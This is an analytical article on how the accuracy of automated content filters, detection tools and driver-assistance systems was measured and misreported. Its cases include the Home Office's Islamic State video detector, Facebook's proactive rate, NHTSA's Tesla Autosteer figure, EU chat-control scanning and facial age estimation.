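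EFA's *Net censorship trial report brings more questions than answers* argued that the trial report left out what mattered most, which was what the government would block and who would decide. Conroy had promised a bill for autumn 2010. In a later reply to a petition, he described voluntary filtering by providers that served about 70 per cent of the country's internet users. The government abandoned the compulsory filter before losing the 2013 election, according to Pyburne and Jolly's (2014) history of the policy for Australia's Parliamentary Library.

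### The Home Office and Islamic State videos

In February 2018 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, announced software to recognise Islamic State propaganda videos. The ministry said in *New technology to help fight terrorist content online* that the tool detected 94 per cent of this propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", and that only 50 out of a million randomly selected videos would need a person to review them. ASI Data Science, a London company, developed the tool with £600,000 of public money, according to Flood (2018). Amber Rudd, the home secretary, told the BBC that she might require its use by law.

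The 94 per cent is recall. The other figure is apparently the share of innocent videos the tool leaves alone, since the remaining 0.005 per cent of a million is 50. Press reports soon confused the two. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *UK government says its AI can spot online extremist propaganda* (2018) credited the tool with "94% accuracy", and Flood applied the 94 per cent to all of Islamic State's online activity, although the tool examined only videos.

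An overblocking rate of 0.005 per cent would be remarkably low. The best of the customised web filters in the COPA study wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of random clean pages, a rate 80 times as high, although Islamic State's videos are a much narrower target than pornography. The Independent's *Isis videos targeted by artificial intelligence that can detect propaganda* reported that a single person could check the borderline cases for the whole of YouTube. That is plausible if the rate is right. If a site received five million videos a day, the tool would wrongly flag 250, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would finish in a little over eight hours.

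The share of correct flags depends on how common Islamic State videos are among uploads. If one upload in 10,000 came from Islamic State, the tool would catch 94 such videos in every million uploads and wrongly flag about 50 others. If one in a million did, it would catch about one and still wrongly flag about 50. Even that might be acceptable if a person checked every flag before the site removed anything.

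It is not clear that a person would have done so. Flood writes that the tool sent "grey area material" to human reviewers, which suggests that it could have blocked the clearer cases itself. The 50 videos in a million might then be only the doubtful ones, and the figure would not show how many lawful videos the tool blocked without human review.

The government said that ASI had trained the model on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos, as Professional Security reported. But it gave the headline rates without saying how many innocent videos were in the test or where they came from. Even if the tool had flagged none of them, ASI would have needed about 60,000 innocent videos to be 95 per cent confident that the true false-positive rate was no higher than 0.005 per cent.

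A random sample would also contain very few news reports or documentaries that show Islamic State footage, the lawful videos that such a tool seems most likely to block. The 94 per cent figure covers only videos that already existed, and once platforms used the tool, Islamic State could edit new ones until they passed. A minister who wanted to compel every platform to install the tool would have needed a test that covered both problems.

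### Facebook's proactive rate

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress in April 2018 that artificial intelligence would increasingly find harmful posts before users reported them. The company measured its progress with a "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that its software had found first. By 2021 the rate for hate speech was over 97 per cent. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* described this as the share of "content deemed hateful or dangerous" that AI removes. Most readers would take that to mean recall, the share of all hate speech on Facebook that the software catches.

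The proactive rate can differ widely from the share of hate speech that Facebook removes. Suppose that users publish 100,000 hateful posts in a month. Facebook removes 3,880 that its software finds and another 120 after users complain. The proactive rate is 97 per cent, because the software found 3,880 of the 4,000 removed posts first, but Facebook has removed only 4 per cent of the hateful posts.

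If *m* is the number of removed posts that machines found first and *u* the number that users reported first, then

proactive rate = *m* / (*m* + *u*).

The formula leaves out the posts that Facebook missed, so the rate would still be 97 per cent even if users had published ten million hateful posts. The rate can also rise when moderation gets worse. If Facebook ignored half of the 120 valid complaints, it would leave 60 more hateful posts on the site, and its proactive rate would rise to 98.5 per cent.

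Facebook's own staff had estimated that the true share was about as low as in this example. In October 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents, some of which the former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. Facebook acted on only 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech and 0.6 per cent of posts that broke its rules on violence and incitement, according to The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021). Citi Newsroom cites another internal estimate, that the technology removed only 1 per cent of posts that broke the company's rules. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, the documents also described software that could not consistently recognise videos of shootings filmed from the attacker's viewpoint and that once confused cockfights with car crashes.

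Outsiders could not check these estimates either. Estimating how much hate speech remains on a site requires people to judge a sample of posts by hand, and reasonable people disagree about what counts. Still, those disagreements would have to be enormous to raise an estimate from 5 per cent to anywhere near 97.

Facebook (2021) denied in a blog post that its systems were failing. It said the proactive rate reflected its progress since 2016, when moderation relied mainly on users' reports. It asked the public to judge it instead by prevalence, the share of content viewed on the site that is hate speech, which it put at less than 1 per cent, down by almost half in nine months. It added that a count of removed posts leaves out posts that its software shows to fewer people because they probably break the rules.

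Prevalence is the better measure of what users experience, because it weights each post by how many times it was viewed. It is a poor measure of the software, though, because it also falls when people write less hate speech. If automated removal caught only 3 to 5 per cent of hateful posts, it can't by itself have halved what users saw, unless those posts were unusually popular. Showing doubtful posts to fewer people may explain much of the fall. Prevalence also doesn't count acceptable posts that the software removed or hid by mistake. Even at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, a billion views would include a million views of hate speech.

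A legislator would therefore have needed recall and the overblocking rate, as well as prevalence, to judge whether Facebook's software worked. The proactive rate measures only the share of removed posts that software found before users reported them.

### Tesla's 40 per cent

Autosteer keeps a Tesla in its lane and is part of Autopilot, a set of driver aids that requires the driver to pay attention at all times. In May 2016 a man in Florida died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In its report, published with the *ODI Resume* (2017), the agency wrote that the "Tesla vehicles crash rate dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". It counted crashes in which an airbag went off. The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million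 miles, according to Electrek.

According to a footnote, the rates covered all the miles the cars had driven, including those driven with Autopilot off. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the sentence the same day without the footnote. Fortune (2017) reported that the data supported his view that Autopilot was preventing accidents. Tesla cited the figure again in March 2018, after another driver died with Autopilot on.

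That May, NHTSA contradicted the company, saying it had made only a "cursory comparison" and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, because a higher rate might have justified further investigation. A quick check was reasonable for that purpose, but NHTSA had published the result as a plain statement about crash rates and let Tesla quote it for 16 months.

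By then Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm in Maryland, was suing for the data. Its paper *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) recounts the dispute. The firm requested the data in February 2017, and NHTSA refused, saying disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against the agency, the government released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

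The spreadsheet showed that much of the mileage data was missing. To compare crash rates before and after installation, NHTSA needed each car's mileage on the day it received Autosteer. For most cars that received it after sale, Tesla's data did not include that figure. It had either one reading from before installation and one from after, or only the one from after. The table shows how NHTSA counted the four main groups of cars.

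| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| One reading before and a later one after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading; NHTSA apparently assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
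| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The published result comes from the bottom row. There were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million, a fall of 39 per cent. But 18 of the 86 crashes involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles before installation, which made the first rate too high.

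NHTSA also left out the miles that 8,881 cars had driven between the reading before installation and the reading after it. Some of these miles were driven before installation and some after. Quality Control Systems Corp. calculated that they totaled about 59 million, 2.6 times the miles NHTSA had counted before installation for the same cars. Including them would lower the rates for both periods, but it would lower the earlier rate more because NHTSA had counted so few miles before installation.

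Only the 5,714 cars with an exact mileage, 13 per cent of the total, allowed a direct comparison. Their crash rate rose by 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The firm did not claim that Autosteer causes crashes, and wrote that it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. Its statistical model had produced the odd result that cars driven further were less likely to have crashed. The data also left out cars scrapped before they could receive Autopilot, which may have made the period before installation look safer than it was.

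A rough correction to the whole data set shows how much the 40 per cent fall depends on the missing miles. Leaving out the 18 crashes that have no matching mileage reduces the earlier rate to 1.05 and the fall to 22 per cent. Dividing the 59 million uncounted miles equally between the two periods then gives a rate of about 0.72 both before and after. The equal split is a guess, but Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, reached a similar result using his own mileage estimates in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (Bishop, 2019). Morgan (2019), in a reply under the same title, quoted him as concluding that Autosteer made "little or no difference" if his analysis was right.

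Other evidence suggests at most a modest benefit. Quality Control Systems Corp. cites an insurance study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which found 13 per cent fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property. Even complete mileage data would not have isolated Autosteer's effect, because Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and other safety features shortly before Autosteer. NHTSA could have compared the cars with Teslas of the same model years that never had Autopilot, but it did not ask Tesla for that data.

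NHTSA replied that it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Insurance Journal (2019) that an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended. Tesla, quoted in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, said that the firm behind the reanalysis had "dismissed" all but 5,714 cars and that the data covered only about 0.5 per cent of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. Randy Whitfield, the firm's president, replied that it had accounted for every car, as its tables confirm. Tesla's objection about the small share of miles applies equally to the 40 per cent figure, which came from the same cars.

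Tesla also pointed to its own newer figures. In the last quarter of 2018, it counted one crash for every 2.9 million miles driven with Autopilot on and one for every 1.6 million with it off. Unlike NHTSA's figures, these separate the miles driven with Autopilot from the rest. But Tesla's manual tells drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and other limited-access roads, where crashes are generally less frequent per mile than in towns, so a gap could appear even if the software prevented no crashes.

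## Scanning private messages for child abuse material in the European Union, 2020 to 2026

European legislators have also had to judge software by its makers' own figures. For years, several email and messaging companies had searched users' messages for images of child sexual abuse. In December 2020 the EU's rules on confidential communications began to cover internet messaging, which made this scanning legally doubtful. A temporary regulation of July 2021 allowed it to continue. In May 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a permanent law under which a court or an independent authority could order a company to scan. Opponents call the plan "chat control".

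The temporary rules and the proposal both require technology that is "sufficiently reliable", meaning it keeps errors as low as possible, but neither sets a maximum error rate. Anyone who wanted to know how often the scanners were wrong had to rely on an annex to the Commission's impact assessment.

### Known images, new images and grooming

A scanner may look for images already identified as abuse, for abuse images not yet identified, or for grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to abuse them.

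Companies use hash matching to find known images. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) describes the most widely used tool, PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with academics at Dartmouth College. PhotoDNA shrinks a picture, converts it to greyscale, applies a filter that brings out its main features, divides the result into sections and calculates simple statistics for each. These statistics form the hash. They change little if someone resizes or recompresses the picture, so the software can look for a close match, not just an identical one, in a list of hashes of known images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit body to which US companies must report abuse material, held the largest list, with about 1.5 million hashes. Two of its experts had to agree on each image before it was added.

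Hash matching can fail if two different pictures produce similar hashes, if the list contains a lawful image, or if an offender alters a picture enough to escape a match. But the software does not have to identify what a picture shows, because people have already reviewed the images on the list.

A new image has no hash on the list, so a classifier has to classify it by its content. Developers train the classifier on abuse images, adult pornography and harmless pictures until it can usually tell them apart. This is much harder than matching hashes, partly because the classifier has to distinguish teenagers from young adults, which even police officers sometimes cannot do from a photograph.

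Tools for detecting grooming analyse the text of a conversation, rate it on a series of characteristics and estimate the probability that it is grooming. The company chooses how high that probability must be before a person should review the conversation. The same words may be innocent between two 15-year-olds but criminal if an adult sends them to a 15-year-old. A tool that works in English may also fail in Hungarian.

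### Where the Commission's figures came from

Annex 8 of the impact assessment gives one headline figure for each task.

| Task | Tool | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | PhotoDNA | No more than 1 false positive in 50 billion | Testimony to the US Congress in 2019 by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA |
| New images | Safer, made by Thorn | 99.9% precision, with 80% of abuse images found | "Data from bench tests", according to a footnote |
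| Grooming | Project Artemis, a Microsoft tool | 88% "accuracy" | Microsoft's report on its own services |

The Commission wrote that the PhotoDNA estimate was "based on testing", but described no test. To be 95 per cent confident of such a low rate, a tester would need to run about 150 billion innocent images without a false match. The figure is therefore more likely to rest partly on calculation than on testing alone. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, notes that no one has published a method for an even lower figure common in the industry, one in a trillion, and that the researcher Steinebach suspected it came from a mixture of evaluation and mathematical derivation.

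It is also unclear what the figure of 50 billion refers to. If it refers to comparisons between two pictures, an image checked against 1.5 million hashes has about a one in 33,000 chance of a false match. The Commission's other evidence makes so high a rate unlikely. It wrote that PhotoDNA had analysed hundreds of billions of images in ten years without anyone raising concerns about accuracy. At a rate of one in 33,000, PhotoDNA would have produced millions of false matches, which reviewers would surely have noticed. PhotoDNA is probably very accurate on ordinary pictures, but outsiders cannot confirm the number because independent researchers have no access to the real list and test on substitute collections, as Wilde points out.

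The figure covers only accidental matches. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, cites a statement by scientists that attackers can make harmless-looking pictures that trigger a match, and that this is possible for every known hashing method of this type. Someone could send such a picture to a person they wanted to incriminate.

Thorn's figures are better defined, because the Commission gave both precision and recall at the same setting. But precision depends on how common abuse images are in the test set, which the annex does not state. Microsoft's later data allow a rough estimate of the effect. In 2024 the company scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. If half of Thorn's test images showed abuse, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08 per cent of the innocent ones. At the same setting on Microsoft's traffic, it would find about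 20,800 abuse images and wrongly flag 7.7 million others, so one flag in 370 would be right. If only one test image in 100 showed abuse, the false flags would fall to about 78,000, and one flag in five would be right.

Microsoft's count includes only the material it found, so the true share of abuse images may be higher. Some companies run a classifier only on accounts where they have already found a known abuse image, which makes each flag much more likely to be correct.

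The 88 per cent figure for grooming is the least well supported of the three. The Commission did not say whether this was precision, recall or the share of all conversations classified correctly. EDRi's *Is this the most criticised draft EU law of all time?* reports that Microsoft itself warned in the public consultation that the figure was unreliable as the Commission had used it.

EDRi also claims that the Commission has "admitted" that its accuracy figures came from suppliers and had not been independently verified. This is EDRi's paraphrase of the reply to a freedom of information request made in 2022 by Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament. The annex supports the claim's substance, since it traces all three figures to a tool's developer or owner and cites no independent test of them.

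One supplier, Thorn, also had a commercial interest. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, recorded that the Commission had consulted Thorn while preparing the law, and that Thorn calls itself a non-governmental organisation but sells detection tools. When a journalist asked for the correspondence, the Commission withheld some of it, arguing that Thorn had only provided expertise. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found that Thorn's business strategy for Safer had also come up, according to heise online's *Chat control & Kutcher*. Thorn told Fortune journalist Meyer (2023) that it made no profit from selling Safer and that it offered policymakers technical expertise that nobody else had. Both claims may be true, and Thorn's figures may be right, but its commercial interest was a reason to have someone else test the software.

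### The Parliament's study and the Commission's reply

The European Parliament's civil liberties committee requested a second assessment, *Proposal for a regulation laying down rules* (2023), which the consultancy Ecorys and academics from several universities wrote for the European Parliamentary Research Service. According to the study, software could detect known images in unencrypted messages with relatively high accuracy. Tools for detecting new images and grooming were "of substantially lower accuracy", and those for grooming were the least accurate. Both would produce high error rates if used on a large scale, and the grooming tools were not good enough in languages other than English. The study concluded that orders to search for new images and grooming would probably be disproportionate, but that the law could be expected to speed up the removal of abuse images and better protect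 children from grooming.

Ecorys and the academics relied on published research, case law and interviews and did not test any software, so their ranking of the three tasks is an expert judgement. They also warned that offenders could alter known images to avoid a match, a risk that the Commission's figure of one in 50 billion does not cover.

The European Commission responded to a draft of the study in its *Comments of the services of the Commission*, which described the accuracy of tools for detecting new images and grooming as "quite high", "according to the providers". Its source was the impact assessment, which had taken the figures from the providers.

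The officials also argued that companies already used these tools at scale. In the previous year, NCMEC had received more than 67,000 reports of grooming, 7,561 of them related to EU countries. The Belgian court in the Scarlet case had reasoned similarly from Audible Magic's list of customers. But the number of reports cannot show how many were correct, because mistaken reports also add to the total.

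Their best argument was that, under the proposal, a new EU Centre would check companies' reports and remove obvious mistakes before police saw them. The Centre would also tell companies when their tools went wrong and supply the only hashes they could use under an order, all of them for material illegal in the EU. These safeguards would protect many innocent people from investigation, though a stranger would still have looked at their private pictures. The study expressed doubt that the Centre could cope with the number of false reports, and neither side had a reliable estimate of that number.

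The officials corrected a common misunderstanding by explaining that the accuracy figures described errors as a share of flagged messages, not of all messages scanned. Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the law, wrote in *Leak on chat control* that a leaked record showed the Commission expected one in ten conversations flagged for grooming to be false alarms. EDRi mistook this for an error rate on all messages. It objected that the Commission had its arithmetic wrong, and that a 10 per cent error rate on the EU's ten billion daily messages would mean a billion false alarms a day. That would be true only if the software flagged one in ten innocent messages. The Commission was consistent in its arithmetic but had no evidence that nine in ten flags would still be right once companies scanned far more people.

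### What companies reported under the temporary rules

The temporary regulation required companies that scanned messages to report their errors every year. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the results for 2023 and 2024.

| Company | Errors in 2023 | Errors in 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
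| Google | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) | Items restored after a user appealed |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Account restrictions reversed after an appeal |
| Microsoft | No rate | No rate | The company called its data insufficient |

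Google's figures are the most informative about known images, because they cover only its hash matching and people checked the flags. About 99 per cent of the flags were right, which supports the Parliament's study on this point. The remaining 1 per cent is not directly comparable with the figure of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, since the first is a share of flags and the second presumably a share of images scanned, and Google may have used a different tool. But for chance matches at the PhotoDNA rate to have caused all 18 errors in 2023, Google would have had to scan about 900 billion images. More likely, its reviewers disagreed with some entries on the list.

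Meta counted an error only when a user appealed and won, so its count missed any error that nobody appealed. YouTube's count of copyright disputes has the same gap. In 2023 users appealed over 254,500 items, about 7 per cent of those Meta had acted on, and Meta restored fewer than one in 20 of the appealed items. The low success rate suggests that most of Meta's flags were correct, but guilty users can appeal too, and some innocent users may not have wanted to argue with a company that had just accused them of sharing abuse images.

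Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, was the only company to report error rates for new images and grooming. One in five of its flags was wrong in 2023 and about one in eight in 2024, roughly 20 times Google's rates for known images. This again fits the study's ranking, though the figures come from one small company. Grooming is presumably more common on Yubo than in the general public's messages, so a larger share of the same tool's flags would probably be wrong elsewhere.

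Google also used a classifier to look for new images, but the error rate it reported covered only hash matching. No company broke down its errors by technology, and none used the standard reporting form, which the Commission had published only in November 2024. The error table covers only false flags, so it does not show what share of abuse material each company missed.

The Commission's discussion of accuracy had become less clear since 2022. It repeated the figure of one in 50 billion and now put Thorn's precision at 99 per cent, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate", but at 99 per cent precision one flag in 100 is wrong, not one in 1,000. For grooming, it cited accuracy figures of 87 per cent from Yubo and 92 per cent from a review of academic research. These are not comparable, because Yubo's figure was the share of flags that moderators confirmed, while the review's was the share of all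 conversations classified correctly.

Evidence of the benefits was no better. The European Commission could not give a reliable total for children identified or offenders convicted, although it wrote that member states had identified thousands of children and that companies had removed millions of images and videos. Many countries did not count children found through scanning separately from others. Germany reported the largest total, 19,344 for 2024, but this may include cases with no connection to the internet. Austria, which counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, found 13 from 15,882 reports in 2023 and six from 18,276 in 2024. Those numbers are small, but police may be able to stop the abuse of each child identified, and many reports concern old images of victims whom police have already found.

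The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the temporary rules were proportionate, but added that there were no indications that they were disproportionate. The companies and governments had reported so little that such indications would have been hard to find.

### False matches and cases that go nowhere

Police and prosecutors see what happens to reports after the companies send them. Both sides of the debate over scanning quote their figures, often without separating software errors from other reasons for dropping a case. The Irish police gave an unusually full breakdown of the 4,192 referrals they received from NCMEC in 2020, in a reply to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that EDRi reproduces.

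| Police category | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address that police could not follow up | 940 | 22% |
| Child abuse material | 852 | 20% |
| Below the threshold | 606 | 14% |
| Age undetermined | 506 | 12% |
| Not child abuse material | 471 | 11% |
| "Viral" | 333 | 8% |
| Self-generated | 75 | 2% |
| Adult | 51 | 1% |
| No category given | 358 | 9% |

Police confirmed abuse material in only a fifth of referrals and ruled it out in only about an eighth, so opponents and supporters of scanning could each truthfully cite a figure in their favour. The 940 referrals with untraceable internet addresses cannot be used to judge accuracy, because police could not identify the user whatever the picture showed. The "viral" cases were probably real abuse images that people had passed on in large numbers. Police confirmed that the referrals they did not pursue included children playing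 on a beach and adult pornography. That contradicts the claim by child protection groups that the tools do not flag innocent family pictures, although the police did not separate errors by hash matching from errors by classifiers.

A flag can fail to produce a prosecution for at least four reasons:

- The software matched or classified the picture wrongly.
- The match was correct, but the picture on the list was not illegal in the country concerned.
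- The picture showed real abuse, but the account holder had committed no crime or meant no harm.
- The account holder probably committed a crime, but police could not trace the person or prove it.

Better software would reduce mistaken matches but not correct matches to lawful pictures, which a better hash database would address. Such lawful pictures may explain a figure from LinkedIn that campaigners often quote. According to EDRi, only 41 per cent of what PhotoDNA flagged on LinkedIn in 2021 was illegal in the EU. EDRi elsewhere calls the other 59 per cent false positives, but it also blames much of the problem on lawful material in the databases, which PhotoDNA would have matched correctly. The percentage may also rest on a small number of cases, because LinkedIn finds very few such images (only two in 2023).

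Prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave Wilde a clear example of the third kind. In 2024 they declined to open around 2,300 investigations because hijackers had taken over people's social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. Although the detections were correct, the suspects were innocent. Even a perfect scanner would have flagged all of these accounts, and a prosecutor would still have had to read every referral. The state's specialist unit has 13 prosecutors, who completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, more than 1,100 each.

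Meta studied 150 accounts that it had reported to NCMEC and similarly estimated that three-quarters of the users had not meant to harm a child and had shared the material out of outrage or as a bad joke. Such sharing may still be a crime, and it still spreads pictures of a real child's abuse.

The most quoted figure merges all these categories. Breyer writes that Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, acknowledged that police found at most 25 per cent of the reported communications to be criminally relevant. He describes the other 75 per cent as false positives and contrasts that figure with Thorn's 0.1 per cent. The two figures aren't comparable, because police can find a report irrelevant for reasons unrelated to the software. But Breyer's figure is the better guide to how many people a scanning law would expose to suspicion without prosecution, which Thorn's bench test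 could not have measured.

North Rhine-Westphalia's unit has also tested classifiers on material that police had already seized from suspects. The classifiers wrongly flagged 5 to 7 per cent of innocent items, including pictures of flowers. They were research systems set to miss as little abuse material as possible, and nobody proposes to use that setting on private messages. Still, the results show that a purpose-built tool set this way can have a much higher error rate than a vendor's best figure.

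### Whether anyone can test a search for new material

Wilde distinguishes between known and new images. Testers can check hash matching because analysts have already decided which images are on the list, but no such list exists for new material. The Commission's proposal attaches stricter conditions to more intrusive searches, but uses the same wording on reliability for all three tasks. Wilde wants the law to treat the search for known material separately, and to require a credible validation plan before anyone uses software to look for new material.

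Wilde also makes the stronger claim that nobody can establish the accuracy of such a search beforehand, "even in principle". This goes too far for precision, the share of flags that are correct. A limited trial before a wider launch can measure it if human reviewers check a sample of the flagged pictures, as Yubo's moderators do. Developers can also estimate recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier finds, by testing it on images that police recently seized by other means and that were not in its training data.

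The claim is much stronger for abuse that nobody has yet discovered. Seized images come from offenders who were caught, and those who were not may produce different material or hide it better. To measure directly what a scanner misses, reviewers would have to inspect a random sample of the messages it let through. At the rate Microsoft reported in 2024, they would have to look at about 370,000 items to find one abuse image, and about 37 million to find 100. Legislators are unlikely to allow strangers to read that many private messages for a test. Wilde's condition would therefore in effect be a ban if a validation plan had to establish recall on undiscovered material, but a serious developer could meet it if the plan only had to cover precision on real traffic and recall on fresh police seizures.

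The European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group (ECLAG), a coalition of child protection groups, argues that the EU should not wait. ECLAG (2025) points out that over 200 companies use detection technology, that some of it has been in service for more than a decade, and that people review suspected new images before anyone treats them as confirmed. In *Fact check Top 9 claims made on the Regulation to fight CSA* (2023), ECLAG argues that scanning ordinary online services makes sense because that is where most children are and where offenders approach them. The coalition also notes that reports fell in 2021 after the legal basis for scanning lapsed, although other data showed the amount of abuse material growing.

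The fall in reports is good evidence that the law affects how much companies scan. It does not show how many children were harmed as a result, since a report may concern a picture that has circulated for years. The argument about delay is strongest for grooming, where a warning may come before the abuse. In one case that the Commission collected from NCMEC reports in 2022, a 45-year-old Austrian coach was arranging to meet a 13-year-old boy that weekend. ECLAG can reasonably argue that legislators should accept many false alarms in searches for grooming, each exposing a private conversation, to avoid one miss that may leave a child with an abuser.

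But that argument is about where to set the threshold, and legislators still need to know how many false alarms each setting produces. ECLAG partly agrees. In its 2023 paper, as EDRi quotes it, the coalition supported having the EU Centre supply test data, and algorithms would have to "meet certain benchmarks" on that data before companies could use them in the EU. This is close to a validation plan. Britain has given its regulator the power to accredit detection technology. ECLAG and Wilde disagree mainly about what should happen until the tests are done. The evidence supports continuing to search for known images during that time, but there is much less evidence for continuing the other two tasks.

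### The law in December 2026

A 2024 amendment extended the temporary rules to 3 April 2026, far longer than the EU had planned, but a further extension met opposition in the Parliament. In March 2026 its members rejected the automated assessment of unknown content by a single vote, according to a statement by Breyer quoted in an update to Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). The rules then lapsed, and Telecompaper's *EU council seeks to reinstate interim measures against online child sexual abuse* reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted a new regulation so that companies could "resume" scanning as soon as possible.

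In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which allows companies to scan private messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. It does not allow them to scan end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the decision on 23 July.

Negotiators were still arguing about the permanent law at the start of December. The Council had dropped the general obligation to scan in November 2025 and now wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent. The Parliament wanted companies to search only the messages of specific suspects, with a judge's approval (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). A negotiating session on 29 September ended without a deal, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer 2026).

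*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, lists searching for new material and for grooming among the points still open in late November. For these two tasks, only Yubo had reported an error rate in 2023 and 2024. The negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. But according to a leaked document described by Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the Irish government, as chair of the Council, then proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on a user's phone before encryption. No provider's error figures cover this kind of scanning.

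Breyer (2026) reported on 1 December, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, that nearly 600 computer security and privacy scientists had signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The member states' ambassadors met the next day, with a new negotiating mandate on their agenda. One idea under discussion was to allow voluntary scanning and add broader detection orders, which would give the Parliament detection orders without the limit it had wanted on them. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought this was far from certain.

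## Automated age checks, 2022 to 2026

An age check screens the user instead of the material. When Judge Reed struck down COPA in 2007, he found that no reliable online age check existed. By the end of 2025, Texas and more than 20 other American states required age checks for pornography, Britain required them for pornography and some other harmful material, and Australia had barred under-16s from holding social media accounts.

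The accuracy of an age check doesn't alone determine how well the law requiring it works. Children may avoid an accurate check by going to sites that don't use it, and even a crude check may deter some children.

### Documents and faces

*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C Age Verification* (2025), by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification company that ran a trial for the Australian government, describes three stages in a document check. Software finds a date of birth in a passport or other official record, confirms that the record belongs to the person at the screen, often by matching a live picture of their face, and tells the website whether they are over the age limit. A date of birth gives an exact age, so a 17-year-old should be no harder to judge than a ten-year-old. Mistakes come from forged or borrowed documents and failed matches. Adults without documents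 can't pass the check.

In facial age estimation, a program trained on photographs of people of known age estimates a user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, and the site compares the estimate with a threshold. The user does not need to show a document, and the site can delete the picture immediately, but people of the same age can look years apart.

Either kind of check can pass a minor (underblocking) or refuse an adult (overblocking). With facial estimation, both mistakes occur mostly among people close to the age limit.

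### Why a small average error matters

Developers usually quote the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times this average. The table shows how often such a system would put someone on the wrong side of the age limit.

| Distance of true age from the limit | Average error of 1 year | Average error of 2.5 years |
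|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 37% |
| 2 years | 6% | 26% |
| 3 years | 1% | 17% |
| 5 years | under 0.01% | 6% |

The best independent measurements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. By August 2025 it covered 33 algorithms. For an age limit of 18, NIST tested a policy called "Challenge 25", under which anyone who appears younger than 25 must prove their age another way. The table gives results for six algorithms on the immigration office photographs.

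| Algorithm | Average error, ages 18–24 | 17-year-olds judged 25 or over | 18-year-olds sent to a second check | All adults sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 2.6 years | 1.9% | 97% | 14% |
| Regula 000 | 2.2 years | 2.4% | 96% | 13% |
| Yoti 003 | 3.3 years | 6.7% | 91% | 9% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 3.2 years | 16.9% | 80% | 14% |
| Viante 000 | 5.0 years | 37.3% | 55% | 4% |
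| Hangzhuo AIlu 001 | 5.9 years | 52.2% | 41% | 5% |

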